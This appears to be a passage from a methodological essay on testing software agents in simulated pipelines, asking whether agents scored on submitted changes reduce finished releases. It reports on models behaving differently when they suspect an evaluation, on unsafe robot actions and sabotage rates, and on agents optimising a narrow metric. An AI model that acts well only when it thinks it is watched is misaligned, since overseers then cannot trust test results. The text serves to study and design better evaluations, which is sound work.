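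The agent's behavior in a simulation is more likely to carry over to a real pipeline than the amount of finished work. An agent that never opens the simulated queue display may well ignore the real one. Testers can check this by running the same agent on a real pipeline, switching it on and off, and comparing its decisions with those in the simulation.

Models may also recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well if it suspects an evaluation or badly if it thinks its actions have no real consequences. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) therefore treats awareness of a simulation separately from awareness of an evaluation. Most of the models it covers considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services were simulated.

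*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, suggests how large the bias might be. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, so suspicion may not explain the whole gap.

Including cases where writing is the bottleneck gives some protection against agents that behave differently when they suspect a test. Such an agent might slow down to seem considerate of others, but it would then lose output in those cases. To do well in every case, it has to read the queues correctly, whether or not it suspects a test. The records of whether it checked the queues and whether it reported a conflict give less protection, because an agent might do both in a test and neither at work.

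It generally helps to make the test environment realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests that use real system prompts and tools, and cites a study of Gemini agents in which more realism and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. A prompt that demands as many changes as possible is such a nudge, so testers should use operators' actual wording. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) had a model continue real conversations. The model showed signs of suspecting a test at a rate much closer to that of ordinary use than traditional tests produced.

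Testers could replay a team's own tasks and review history. But the history shows only how reviewers handled the number of changes they received at the time. If the agent submits twice as many, the testers have to model how reviewers would respond.

### What would count against the concern

Suppose a trial of whole teams finds that agents raise submitted changes by 40 percent and accepted releases by 35 percent, with a margin of error of a few points. Suppose also that changes wait no longer than before and defects are no more common three months later. That would be strong evidence that such teams don't have the problem. If releases rose by only 10 percent, the trial would contradict the claim that agents reduce output but support the claim that most of the gain in submitted changes doesn't reach releases. If the estimate for releases ranged from a 20 percent fall to a 40 percent rise, the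 trial would support neither conclusion.

The most reassuring result in the simulation would be that agents scored on submissions finish as much work as agents scored on releases, wherever the bottleneck is and without instructions about queues. This would suggest that a narrow score does little harm when agents understand the pipeline. If the two groups matched only when agents could see the queues, operators whose agents can't see later stages would still have reason to worry.

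Testers should decide before they start how large a difference must be to matter, since with enough runs even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. They might, for instance, treat a loss of less than 5 percent of finished items as unimportant.
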